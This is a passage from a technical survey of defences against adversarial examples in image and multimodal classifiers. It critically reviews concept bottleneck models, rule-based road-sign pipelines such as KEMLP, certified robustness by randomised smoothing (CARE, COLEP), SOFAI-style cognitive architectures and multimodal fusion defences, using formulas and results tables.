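| Separate part and class stages, as in Sitawarin and colleagues | 67.3% | 38.7% |

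So 8,000 hours of work raised robust accuracy by one point at this budget. Even that gain depended on the design, since three simpler designs with the same labels did worse than a network with no part labels. The gain was 2.7 points against $\ell_2$ perturbations, which were not used in training. Li, Liu and colleagues had already gained 1.5 points over the best earlier ResNet50 just by improving the ordinary training recipe.

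They also compared the networks' mistakes on distorted pictures with people's, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding parts raised it only to 0.261.

### Concepts with names

Concept bottleneck models apply the same two-stage idea to properties as well as parts. A network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and a simple second stage, often linear, chooses the class from these predictions alone. The design is meant to let people see why the model gave an answer, but some researchers hoped it would also filter out perturbations.

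Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, designed attacks that erase a concept or introduce a false one, and found existing models vulnerable. Their remedy was again adversarial training. By contrast, another group reported in 2024 that a concept stage made networks more robust to weak and moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, trace the conflict to what each group measured. An attack that changes several concepts but leaves the class correct counts as a success only if the study measures changes to the concepts.

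Their own experiments used an image generator to make pictures of birds. The concept model was more robust than an ordinary classifier when the attacker altered the generator's internal code, but less robust when the attacker flipped named concepts, such as wing colour, before the generator drew the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that neither model was consistently more robust. Changes like these can alter what a bird looks like, so the results provide little evidence about how the models handle tiny changes to pixels.

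Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, claims that with a training penalty called SPECTRA, the smallest change to the concept values that alters the class grew from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy fell by 2.2%. The larger figure cannot be a real distance, because the model has 312 concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If the nearest class boundary were 4,200 away from even one picture, the model would give every picture the same label. The penalty also acts only on the final layer, not on the network that computes concepts from pixels, which is where an attacker starts.

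Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, turn the argument about altering several parts into a precise rule. Their model first predicts attributes, then maps them to classes using a learned table of probabilities. They prove that an attack cannot shift the class probabilities by more than it shifts the attribute probabilities, so the second stage adds no weakness, though it doesn't remove any either.

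They then change the second stage so that it tolerates mistakes. Let $d$ be the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. The model accepts up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes and still assigns the picture to the nearest class. A no-entry sign might have the attributes red, circle and slash. If every other sign differs from it and from each other in at least three attributes, then $r = 1$, and "blue, circle, slash" still counts as no entry. Error-correcting codes repair damaged messages in the same way.

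The tolerance disappears if any two classes differ in only one or two attributes, which is likely with a long list of similar classes. Chen and Zhao report that their model resisted three kinds of attack better than existing concept bottleneck models did, but those attacks targeted chosen attributes rather than the final class. A stronger test would use the gradient of the class scores to find the $r + 1$ attributes that are easiest to change together.

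## Road signs: rules that combine several models, and guarantees

A single network usually predicts all of an object's parts or concepts, so one perturbation can change all those predictions together. Another approach trains separate models for the class and for its attributes, then combines their predictions with explicit rules. Much of this work uses road signs, whose shapes and symbols follow fixed standards. The first such system was far more robust than a single classifier in its designers' tests, but they never optimised an attack directly against the whole system. Later systems have mathematical guarantees against every attack within a stated budget, though the budgets are small.

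### Rules for and against a label

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system that adds auxiliary models to a main classifier. Each auxiliary model detects an attribute, such as an octagonal border. KEMLP uses rules linking attributes and classes to correct the main model's answer, whereas some defences use rules only to reject suspicious inputs. In a permissive rule, an attribute implies a class, for example "a sign with the word STOP on it is a stop sign". In a preventative rule, a class implies an attribute, for example "a stop sign is an octagon".

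A factor graph weighs the rules against the main model. It consists of variables (here the models' outputs and the final answer) and factors that link them, each with a weight. The probability of an answer grows exponentially with the total weight of the factors it satisfies. For the question of whether a sign is a stop sign, this works out as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{not stop})} = b + w_*(2s_* - 1) + \sum_{i} w_i s_i - \sum_{j} w_j (1 - s_j)$$

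Here $s_*$ is 1 if the main model outputs "stop sign" and 0 otherwise. Each $s_i$ is the output of a model behind a permissive rule, and each $s_j$ is the output of a model behind a preventative rule. These outputs are also 1 or 0. The $w$ values are weights, and $b$ is a constant.

Detecting the word STOP raises the score, but failing to detect it does not lower the score, since dirt might cover the word. A missing octagon lowers the score, but detecting one does not raise it.

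Suppose the main model has weight 2, the text rule has weight 3, the octagon rule has weight 4, and $b = 0$. An attacker perturbs a picture of a stop sign so that the main model no longer recognises the sign.

| Main model | Text model | Octagon model | Log-odds | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | Correct | Correct | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |
| Fooled | Fooled | Correct | −2 | 12% |
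| Fooled | Correct | Fooled | −2 + 3 − 4 = −3 | 5% |

The two auxiliary models correct the mistake unless the attacker also fools either of them. Fooling the octagon model does more damage, because a missing octagon counts as evidence against the right label.

The opposite attack makes the main model mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign. The log-odds are then 2 − 4 = −2, so the octagon model corrects the error by itself. The text model does not contribute, because the absence of the word STOP does not change the log-odds.

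### A theorem about independent errors

Gürel and colleagues prove a condition under which the combined system is more accurate than the main model, averaged over clean and attacked images. They assume that the models make independent errors once the true class is fixed, on both clean and attacked images. They also assume that the main model is equally accurate on stop signs and on other signs.

Each auxiliary model has a truth rate $\alpha$ and a false rate $\epsilon$. For a permissive model, these are the probabilities of detecting the attribute on a stop sign and on some other sign. For a preventative model, they are the probabilities of finding the attribute missing on some other sign and on a real stop sign. Suppose there are $n$ models of each kind. Let $a_D$ be the main model's accuracy on one type of image $D$ (clean or attacked), and $a$ its average accuracy over both types. The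 combined system is better if, for both types of image,

$$\gamma_D = \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(a_D - \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_k \alpha_{k,D} - \sum_{k'} \epsilon_{k',D}\Big) \;>\; \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\log\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

One sum is over the permissive models and the other is over the preventative models, with the two groups assigned to the sums in whichever way gives the smaller result. The condition is easier to meet with many auxiliary models that are often right and seldom wrong.

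The condition is hard to meet with few auxiliary models. In the experiments, each sign has one permissive and one preventative rule, so $n = 1$ for each yes-or-no question. Even with perfect auxiliary models, $\gamma_D$ then cannot exceed 0.75, and the inequality can hold only if the main model's average accuracy is below roughly a quarter. The main models in the experiments were much more accurate than that. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the system may still help, though the theorem does not show that it does.

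A special case shows what a larger number of models could achieve. Suppose the main model is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and all the auxiliary models have the same $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. The system's average accuracy is then at least

$$1 - e^{-n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2}$$

With a truth rate of 80%, a false rate of 20% and ten models of each kind, that is at least 97%. (The paper prints $2n$ instead of $n$ in the exponent, but its proof counts $n$ independent votes where there are $2n$. The accuracy still approaches 100% as $n$ grows.)

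These results depend mainly on the assumption that the models' errors are independent on attacked images, which an adaptive attacker would try to violate. If an attack fools the text model on 20% of images and the octagon model on 20%, it would fool both on only 4% if their errors were independent. An attacker who optimises one perturbation against both models may fool them on the same images, so the overlap could be as high as 20%. Adding more auxiliary models would then help much less than the formula suggests.

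### How KEMLP reads a sign

Gürel and colleagues chose 12 types of German road sign, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels. They wrote 24 rules, a permissive and a preventative one for each sign. Six signs have a border that no other sign in the set shares, so both rules for each of these signs use the border. For the other six, the permissive rule has to use the sign's content, such as the digits on a speed limit sign or the direction of an arrow.

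The system contains 19 models. The auxiliary models receive only part of each image. GrabCut, a segmentation method from 2004 that uses no neural network, first separates the sign from its background. To recognise the sign's border, the system keeps only the border pixels and passes them to a small neural network. To recognise the sign's content, it keeps only the content, traces the edges and passes the outline to another network.

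This preprocessing should make the auxiliary models fail on different images from the main model, but the auxiliary models' failures are less likely to be independent of each other. In the system as built, both rules about stop signs rely on the octagonal border, and there is no text model like the one in the worked example. If GrabCut cuts out the wrong region, both rules may fail at once.

The main model is almost perfect on clean images, so choosing the weights by training on those images would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore randomly flipped its answer in some training examples, which forces the system to rely on the auxiliary models as well. They never flipped the auxiliary models' answers, so the weights are suited to attacks on the main model only.

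They tried shares of flipped examples from 0% to 100% and reported the best result for each type of attack. The best share was 80% for white-box attacks on whole images, 40% for stickers, and 20% for black-box attacks and common corruptions. A real system would have to use one share for all of them. A fixed share of 50% also improved robustness across their 46 attacks and corruptions. But the tables give the same clean accuracy for shares of 20% and 80%, which is unlikely if they measured each separately, so it is uncertain how much each share reduces clean accuracy.

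### Results on attacks and corruptions

The table compares two main models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at 8/255, each with and without the rest of KEMLP. "White-box" means the attacker had the gradients of the main model only. The JPEG and elastic attacks use gradients to choose the worst distortion of a certain kind, and the figures are for the stronger of two budgets.

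| Test | Ordinary | With KEMLP | Adversarially trained | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| White-box PGD, 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| White-box PGD, 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| White-box JPEG attack | 27.0% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 68.7% |
| White-box elastic attack | 24.3% | 52.4% | 24.5% | 49.3% |
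| Black-box attack on the whole system, 8/255 | 60.5% | 76.2% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| Contrast corruption | 57.6% | 72.4% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| Fog corruption | 76.2% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 67.4% |

KEMLP raised accuracy under every attack and corruption in the table, often by 20 points or more. On clean images it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about one point, but it recovered a little over half of the accuracy that the adversarially trained network had lost through that training. The gains on distortions are the most convincing, because adversarial training at 8/255 gave no protection against the JPEG and elastic attacks and made the network worse on fog and low contrast. Only three of 15 common corruptions (fog, low contrast and brightness) lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by more than ten points, and the gain on brightness was about four points.

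The sticker test used only 40 pictures of American stop signs, and the researchers added stickers from an earlier attack digitally instead of photographing real ones. That attack targeted the same type of main classifier, with no knowledge of the octagon models. A network trained to withstand rectangular patches kept 90% accuracy by itself, and KEMLP raised this to 100%, a difference of four pictures.

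### What a direct attack would look like

Some steps of KEMLP have no useful gradient, so Gürel and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on the complete system. Their only attack on the whole system transferred perturbations from a substitute, an ordinary classifier trained on KEMLP's answers for the training images.

They found gains under this attack too and concluded that the robustness does not come only from gradient masking. The attack is too weak to provide much evidence for that. The substitute has the same architecture as the main model but lacks GrabCut and edge detection, so its perturbations are more likely to fool the main model than the auxiliary models. With an ordinary main model, KEMLP also scored higher under this attack (76.2%) than under the attack on the main model alone (71.8%), although the two tests used different weights.

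A stronger attack would use methods already known in 2018. GrabCut mainly selects which pixels to keep, so an attacker could run it normally, treat that selection as fixed when computing the gradient, and replace the edge detector with a smooth approximation. This would give usable gradients for the auxiliary networks, so one perturbation could target both the main model and the relevant border model. The attacker could also search for a perturbation without gradients by querying the complete system.

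Gürel and colleagues tried neither approach, so the white-box rows cover only an attacker who targets one of 19 models. Comparing these results with those of an adversarially trained network under full attack therefore favours KEMLP. KEMLP's real robustness could be much lower.

### A guarantee from noise

A mathematical guarantee avoids this dependence on the attacker's skill. Most of the later work uses randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image that also certified R-Blur. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. If $p_A$ is the probability of the winning answer under noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, no $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

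$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. Noisy copies of the clean image and of the attacked image cover almost the same range of pictures, so for any classifier, the share of votes for each class can change only a little.

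The probabilities are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, usually 99.9%. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2 times $\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

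### Carrying the bounds through the rules

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, certify a system much like KEMLP in two stages. They smooth each model separately by averaging its output probability over noisy copies of the image. If this average is $g(x)$ on the clean image, then for every perturbation $\eta$ with an $\ell_2$ size of at most $C$,

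$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(g(x)) - \frac{C}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; g(x+\eta) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(g(x)) + \frac{C}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For example, if an octagon model outputs 0.95 on average, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.25, an attacker can move the output only between 0.87 and 0.98.

The next stage calculates how much the final answer can change if every model's output stays within its range. The rules form a Markov logic network, a factor graph built from weighted logical statements. Each way of making the statements true or false is a "possible world", weighted by how well it matches the models' outputs and by which rules it satisfies. The probability of a stop sign is the total weight of the worlds that contain one, divided by the total weight of all worlds.

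Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stop-sign model whose output an attacker could lower to 0.3 and a text model whose output could fall only to 0.9. The stop-sign model's answer is not safe by itself, since 0.3 is below one half. Now add the rule that the word STOP implies a stop sign, with a weight of, say, $w = 3$. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' outputs, adding up the four possible worlds gives

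$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{p\,e^w}{p\,e^w + (1-p)\big(q + (1-q)\,e^w\big)}$$

This increases with both $p$ and $q$, so the worst case is $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, which gives 0.75, and the answer is safe. If the attacker could lower the text model's output to 0.5, the result would be 0.45, and the guarantee would fail.

This calculation lets the attacker push every model to its worst value at the same time, rather than assuming that the models' errors are independent. It therefore gives a much stronger kind of guarantee than the theorem behind KEMLP.

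### Why the reasoning step is hard to verify

The example has only four possible worlds, but each additional yes-or-no statement doubles the number, so the road-sign system, with its 25 models, has about 34 million. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of such a network is, in general, at least as hard as computing its probabilities. Computing them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and researchers know of no method that is efficient in every case. The result matters for verifying other neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, because their reasoning step often has this form.

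Even when the totals are easy to compute, finding the attacker's best choice within all the ranges is difficult. Let $Z_1$ be the total weight of the worlds with a stop sign and $Z_2$ that of all worlds. A simple upper bound on the probability divides the largest possible $Z_1$ by the smallest possible $Z_2$. This is safe but loose, because the two extremes may need different outputs from the same models. Yang and colleagues tighten it with a number $\lambda_i$ for each model:

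$$\ln P \;\le\; \max_{\epsilon}\Big[\ln Z_1(\epsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i \epsilon_i\Big] - \min_{\epsilon'}\Big[\ln Z_2(\epsilon') + \sum_i \lambda_i \epsilon'_i\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon'_i$ are changes to model $i$'s output. The added terms cancel when the two are equal, and a suitable $\lambda_i$ offsets the benefit of letting them differ. The bound is valid for any choice of the $\lambda_i$, so a computer can try many values and keep the tightest bound. When a $\lambda_i$ is at least 0 or at most −1, each extreme lies at one end of the model's range, so only the two ends need checking. A similar formula gives the lower bound. Certifying one road sign took 5.4 seconds.

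The table shows certified accuracy on the 12 German signs, using the best noise level for each method and budget. The second column shows the budget spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image.

| $\ell_2$ budget | Average change per colour value | Smoothing alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.6/255 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
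| 1.00 | 4.6/255 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The rules add five points at the smallest budget and less than one at the largest. This gain is much smaller than KEMLP's, perhaps partly because the attacker can now change all the models' outputs. As the ranges widen, they start to include outputs that fit some other sign, and the rules cannot exclude those.

Some results at individual noise levels are hard to explain. At $\sigma = 0.12$ and a budget of 0.5, smoothing alone certifies no images, while the system with rules certifies 73.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the zero to a loose statistical bound on the single model. But if every model's output range is wide enough to change its answer, an attacker could in principle make the outputs all match a different sign, and the rules should then support the wrong label. The two methods may estimate the outputs differently, which would make these rows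 a poor comparison.

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to news about nine companies' shares. One model extracts prices, another extracts percentage changes, and arithmetic links them, so a rise from 100 to 110 must be 10%. When an attacker could change each model's output by up to 0.9, certified accuracy was 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without. This limit applies to the models' outputs, not the text, so the result does not show how many words an attacker would have to alter.

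### CARE and the larger rule sets

In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) handle far more rules by approximating the reasoning. Their largest test uses AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes such as "furry" or "has a tail". They added 28 broader groups, such as big cats, for a total of 163 statements and 1,590 rules. There are about $10^{49}$ possible worlds, too many to add up one by one.

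CARE trains a graph convolutional network to estimate the result. Each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements that appear in the same rule. Information passes along the edges, so a high score for "furry" can raise the score for "panda". Training alternates between two steps:

1. It keeps the rule weights fixed and adjusts the graph network to match the Markov logic network's probabilities, and also the correct labels.
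2. It keeps the graph network fixed and adjusts the rule weights to fit the graph network's answers.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of edges instead of doubling with each statement.

Zhang and colleagues smooth the complete system instead of each model, so the approximation does not weaken the guarantee the way it normally would. They add noise to the picture, run all the models and the graph network on each noisy copy, and count the final answers. The formula for the radius applies to any classifier, so it holds for this one even if the graph network makes mistakes in its reasoning. The guarantee is only that CARE's answer will not change within that radius, even where exact logic would give a different answer.

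They certified 500 pictures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table uses the best noise level for each method, and the third column shows the best of five other smoothing methods.

| $\ell_2$ budget | Average change per colour value | Best other method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.3/255 | 76.2% | 91.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 56.8% | 78.2% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
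| 2.4 | 1.6/255 | 31.6% | 56.0% |

CARE has a 26-point advantage at a budget of 2.0, but much of it exists without an attack. At the noise level used for that row, CARE classified 87.0% of pictures correctly at a budget of 0, compared with 54.0% for the best other method. At a budget of 2.0, both kept about the same share of their initial accuracy, 71% for CARE and 67% for the other method. CARE's main strength therefore seems to be recognising animals in very noisy pictures.

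The attribute labels alone do not explain this. A single network trained to predict the animal and the attributes together reached only 34.0% at a budget of 2.0, and combining several ordinary animal classifiers gave 26.8%. However, CARE uses one ResNet50 for the animals and another for each of the 85 attributes, so certifying one picture takes at least 860,000 ResNet50 runs.

The attributes probably help because they are redundant. AwA2 gives each species a fixed list of 85 yes-or-no attributes. If two species differ on 20 of them, several models can be wrong and the predicted list will still be closer to the right one. Chen and Zhao's 2025 concept model turns this redundancy into an explicit limit on the number of wrong attributes.

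The results on other datasets fit this explanation. Word50 contains images of 50 five-letter words. Five letters can form almost 12 million strings, so the word list rules out nearly every error. CARE raised certified accuracy on this dataset from 24.8% to 73.6% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. On road signs, which have far fewer attributes and where the classifier was stronger to start with, it gained about one point at a budget of 0.4 (84.4%, against 83.3%). For malicious PDF files, where the attacker may change up to seven yes-or-no features, certified accuracy rose from 22.6% to 54.5%.

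### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For each image in a separate calibration set, it scores how poorly the true label fits the classifier's output. With 99 calibration images, it uses the 90th-smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, it returns every label whose score is at or below that threshold. The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, but an attacker who perturbs the new image breaks that condition.

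*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses rules to correct the classifier's probabilities before building the sets. It replaces the Markov logic network with probabilistic circuits, graphs of additions and multiplications that compute the required totals exactly in one pass, which avoids CARE's approximation error. Rules about different attributes can go into separate circuits, and COLEP then averages the circuits' results, giving more weight to circuits that are more often right on the data.

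In their example, an attacker makes the main model give a speed limit sign a 90% probability of being a stop sign, while the octagon model correctly outputs 0. With a rule of weight $w$ that stop signs are octagons, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\,e^w + 0.9}$$

A weight of 1 lowers the probability only to 77%, and a weight of 3 lowers it to 31%. The correction overturns the wrong answer once $w$ exceeds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the attacker fools the octagon model into outputting 1, the rule has no effect at any weight and the probability stays at 90%.

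Kang and colleagues use randomised smoothing to bound each model's output and carry the bounds through the circuits. This gives two guarantees against $\ell_2$ perturbations. The system can enlarge its prediction sets so that they still contain the true label 90% of the time under attack, or it can keep the usual sets and compute how far this coverage could fall. Kang and colleagues also prove that rules improve both coverage and accuracy if the auxiliary models are good enough, and report higher certified coverage than earlier methods on road signs, CIFAR-10 and AwA2.

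Coverage has to be judged together with set size, because a set of every label always contains the right one. A set of "stop" and "no entry" might be enough for a car to brake, whereas "stop" and "speed limit 120" would not help. The guarantee is also an average over images, so coverage could be much lower for a rare type of sign.

### What the guarantees leave out

All the guarantees for images hold only for perturbations within a set $\ell_2$ limit, which stickers easily exceed. A sticker of 5 × 5 pixels on a 32 × 32 colour picture covers 75 values. Changing each by half its range gives an $\ell_2$ size of $0.5 \times \sqrt{75} \approx 4.3$, more than four times the largest limit in the road-sign tests. The guarantees therefore do not cover the physical attack on which KEMLP had its most striking result. They also do not cover fog, rotation or a new camera.

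The guarantees apply only to the smoothed system. If someone certifies a model using 10,000 noisy copies of each image but then runs it only once per image to save time, the guarantees don't cover the version in use.

A guarantee can hold even when a rule is false, because it only shows that the answer is stable. For example, stop signs in Japan are red triangles that point downwards. A system with a strong rule that stop signs are octagons could reject them all, and smoothing could certify the wrong answer with a large radius. Certified accuracy would reveal the problem if the test images included Japanese signs, but not if they were all German.

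## Cognitive architectures and slow reasoning

The road-sign systems add explicit rules to a classifier, but they only recognise signs. A cognitive architecture imitates people more broadly by combining perception, memory, reasoning and action in one system. Some researchers expect such systems to resist adversarial examples because people do, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. The available evidence comes from simpler systems that each share one feature with cognitive architectures. Attackers could fool networks that combine several senses by targeting any one sense, until the networks were trained against such attacks. Longer reasoning did little to protect models whose vision was not already robust.

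### What a cognitive architecture contains

In a typical cognitive architecture, a perception module turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Working memory holds whatever matters for the current task, and long-term memory stores facts and skills. A reasoning process uses both to choose the next action, and a motor module carries it out.

Soar and ACT-R are two of the best-known cognitive architectures. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Soar is mainly for building general AI agents, while ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour. Both work with symbols, such as "red sign ahead", rather than pixels, though *Cybonto* (2021) notes that developers can attach deep-learning systems to them. Such an architecture needs something, today usually a deep network, to turn a photograph into symbols. An attack on the pixels reaches that network before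 any reasoning starts.

### The argument from human reasoning

Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, a survey, make the case for cognitive architectures as a defence. Their argument has three steps:

1. Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses of deep networks, and most of them cause people no difficulty.
2. People owe this resistance to the way they perceive and reason, which they develop over a lifetime of solving problems.
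3. A system that perceives and reasons like a person should therefore resist the attacks too.

They concede that designers of cognitive architectures seldom consider adversarial attacks, so any robustness would be a by-product of pursuing general intelligence. They limit the claim to architectures that can keep learning, and favour hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, such as the robot system IMPACT.

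The claim that people resist adversarial examples is mostly right for small perturbations, although Google DeepMind (2024) reported that adversarial images can subtly influence human perception. The explanation that people resist them by reasoning is much weaker. At the smallest perturbation budgets, people cannot tell the attacked picture from the original, so they have nothing odd to reason about. Whatever protects them probably acts during perception. Reasoning could matter more for visible attacks, such as stickers on a stop sign, which a driver notices and ignores.

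The conclusion also depends on which parts of human cognition the system copies. Soar imitates how people use memory and choose actions, so attaching an ordinary image classifier to it does not make the classifier harder to fool.

### SOFAI and the answer that nobody checks

Mumuni and Mumuni's main example of a suitable design is SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, based it on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition (system 1) and deliberate reasoning (system 2). A "metacognitive" module, which monitors the system's own thinking, chooses between them:

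1. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience and states its confidence.
2. A quick check accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, or if there is too little time or memory to do more.
3. Otherwise, a more careful check estimates whether the slow solver is worth its cost.

In the version that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues were developing, the careful check comes down to the condition

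$$R_{\text{slow}} - c\,R_{\text{fast}} > C$$

Here $R_{\text{slow}}$ is the reward expected from the slow solver and $C$ is the cost of running it. $R_{\text{fast}}$ is the reward expected from the fast solver's answer, based on past experience, and $c$ is the fast solver's confidence.

Suppose $R_{\text{fast}} = 10$, $R_{\text{slow}} = 9.5$ and $C = 1$. If the fast solver is 60% confident about a difficult picture, the difference is 9.5 − 0.6 × 10 = 3.5, so the slow solver runs. If an attacker perturbs the picture so that the fast solver gives a wrong label with 99% confidence, the difference becomes 9.5 − 0.99 × 10 = −0.4, and the slow solver does not run. The quick check would probably have accepted the answer before this calculation. The attacker needs no new technique, because PGD can raise the probability of a wrong label to almost any level on an undefended network. An attacker could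 also keep the system so busy that it has no time for slow reasoning and accepts every fast answer.

The slow solver may not help even when it runs. *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes system 2 as using the information system 1 has prepared with little or no modification. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) proposes an image classifier with a larger role for the slow part, which checks the evidence for alternative labels through yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sign has eight sides. However, the answers come from the fast perceptual networks and are all based on one internal representation of the object, so a single perturbation could falsify every answer.

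Researchers have tested SOFAI on tasks without an attacker. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) applies it to finding a path across a grid with constraints. In *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues found that SOFAI solved a wider range of planning problems than existing planners, with an acceptable trade-off between time and accuracy. A later version, in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. None of this work shows how the metacognitive module handles an attack that makes the fast solver confidently wrong.

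### Combining several senses

Mumuni and Mumuni also attribute human robustness to the way the brain combines sight, hearing, touch and smell. In the standard statistical model, each sense gives an estimate, and more reliable senses count for more. If two sensors measure a distance as $d_1$ and $d_2$, with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{d_1/\sigma_1^2 + d_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

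Combining sensors limits the damage from an attack on one of them only while the system can tell which one is more reliable. Suppose a car is 20 metres away. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, has a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a stereo camera has one of 1 metre. If an attacker makes the camera report 30 metres, the combined estimate is only 22 metres. But if the attack also makes the camera's error appear to be 0.1 metres, the estimate rises to 29.6 metres.

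A system can instead process input from each sense separately and require the results to agree. In the survey's example, a robot concludes that two cars have crashed only if it sees them touching and hears a loud noise. An attacker must then fool both senses to fake a crash, but only one to hide a real crash.

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, used PGD to attack networks that recognise events in videos from one frame and the soundtrack. They used two datasets, one of 11 musical instruments and one of 27 human actions, such as chopping wood.

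| Input to the network | Instruments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound, no attack | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Picture and sound, sound attacked | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Picture and sound, picture attacked | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Picture and sound, both attacked | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Picture only, no attack | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| Sound only, no attack | 59.6% | 36.0% |

An attacker who altered only the audio reduced accuracy at recognising instruments in videos to 13.5%, although the picture alone would have given 81.7%. Adding audio improved accuracy on clean videos but gave the attacker another input to alter. The network joins the audio and visual features into one list and passes it to a final layer, so extreme values from one can outweigh correct information from the other.

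### Finding the odd one out

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in networks with three inputs, even when the attacker did not know how the network combined them. They added a small network that compares the three sets of features and estimates which input, if any, is inconsistent with the others.

The final layers combine the inputs in four ways. Three combinations leave out one input each, and the fourth uses them all. If $e_i$ is the result without input $i$, $e_4$ is the result with all three, and $o_i$ is the estimated probability that each combination is the right one to use, the output is

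$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

They trained only the comparison network and the combining layers on adversarial examples, and left the networks that extract features from each input unchanged. The tests covered recognising kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound, and detecting cars from a camera picture and two depth maps. The last column shows what the system could achieve if it always left out the right input. Figures are accuracy for activities and average precision for cars.

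| Task and attacked input | Ordinary combination | Odd-one-out defence | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, none | 30.2% | 31.4% | n/a |
| Activities, frames | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Activities, motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Activities, sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars, none | 93.5% | 90.6% | n/a |
| Cars, camera picture | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars, LiDAR depth map | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
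| Cars, stereo depth map | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

This is one of the better results for a defence inspired by human perception. Yang and colleagues computed the attacks through the complete system, including the comparison network, but used only ten PGD steps. The defence worked best for cars, where the three inputs contain largely the same information. The comparison network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time for cars, compared with 73% to 89% for activities.

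The defence assumes that the attacker can change only one input. If someone altered two of the three consistently, the untouched one would appear to be the altered one. The inputs are also not fully independent, because the stereo depth map comes from camera images. A sticker on a car could affect both the picture and the depth map. These digital attacks on single inputs do not cover that case.

### One object, several sensors

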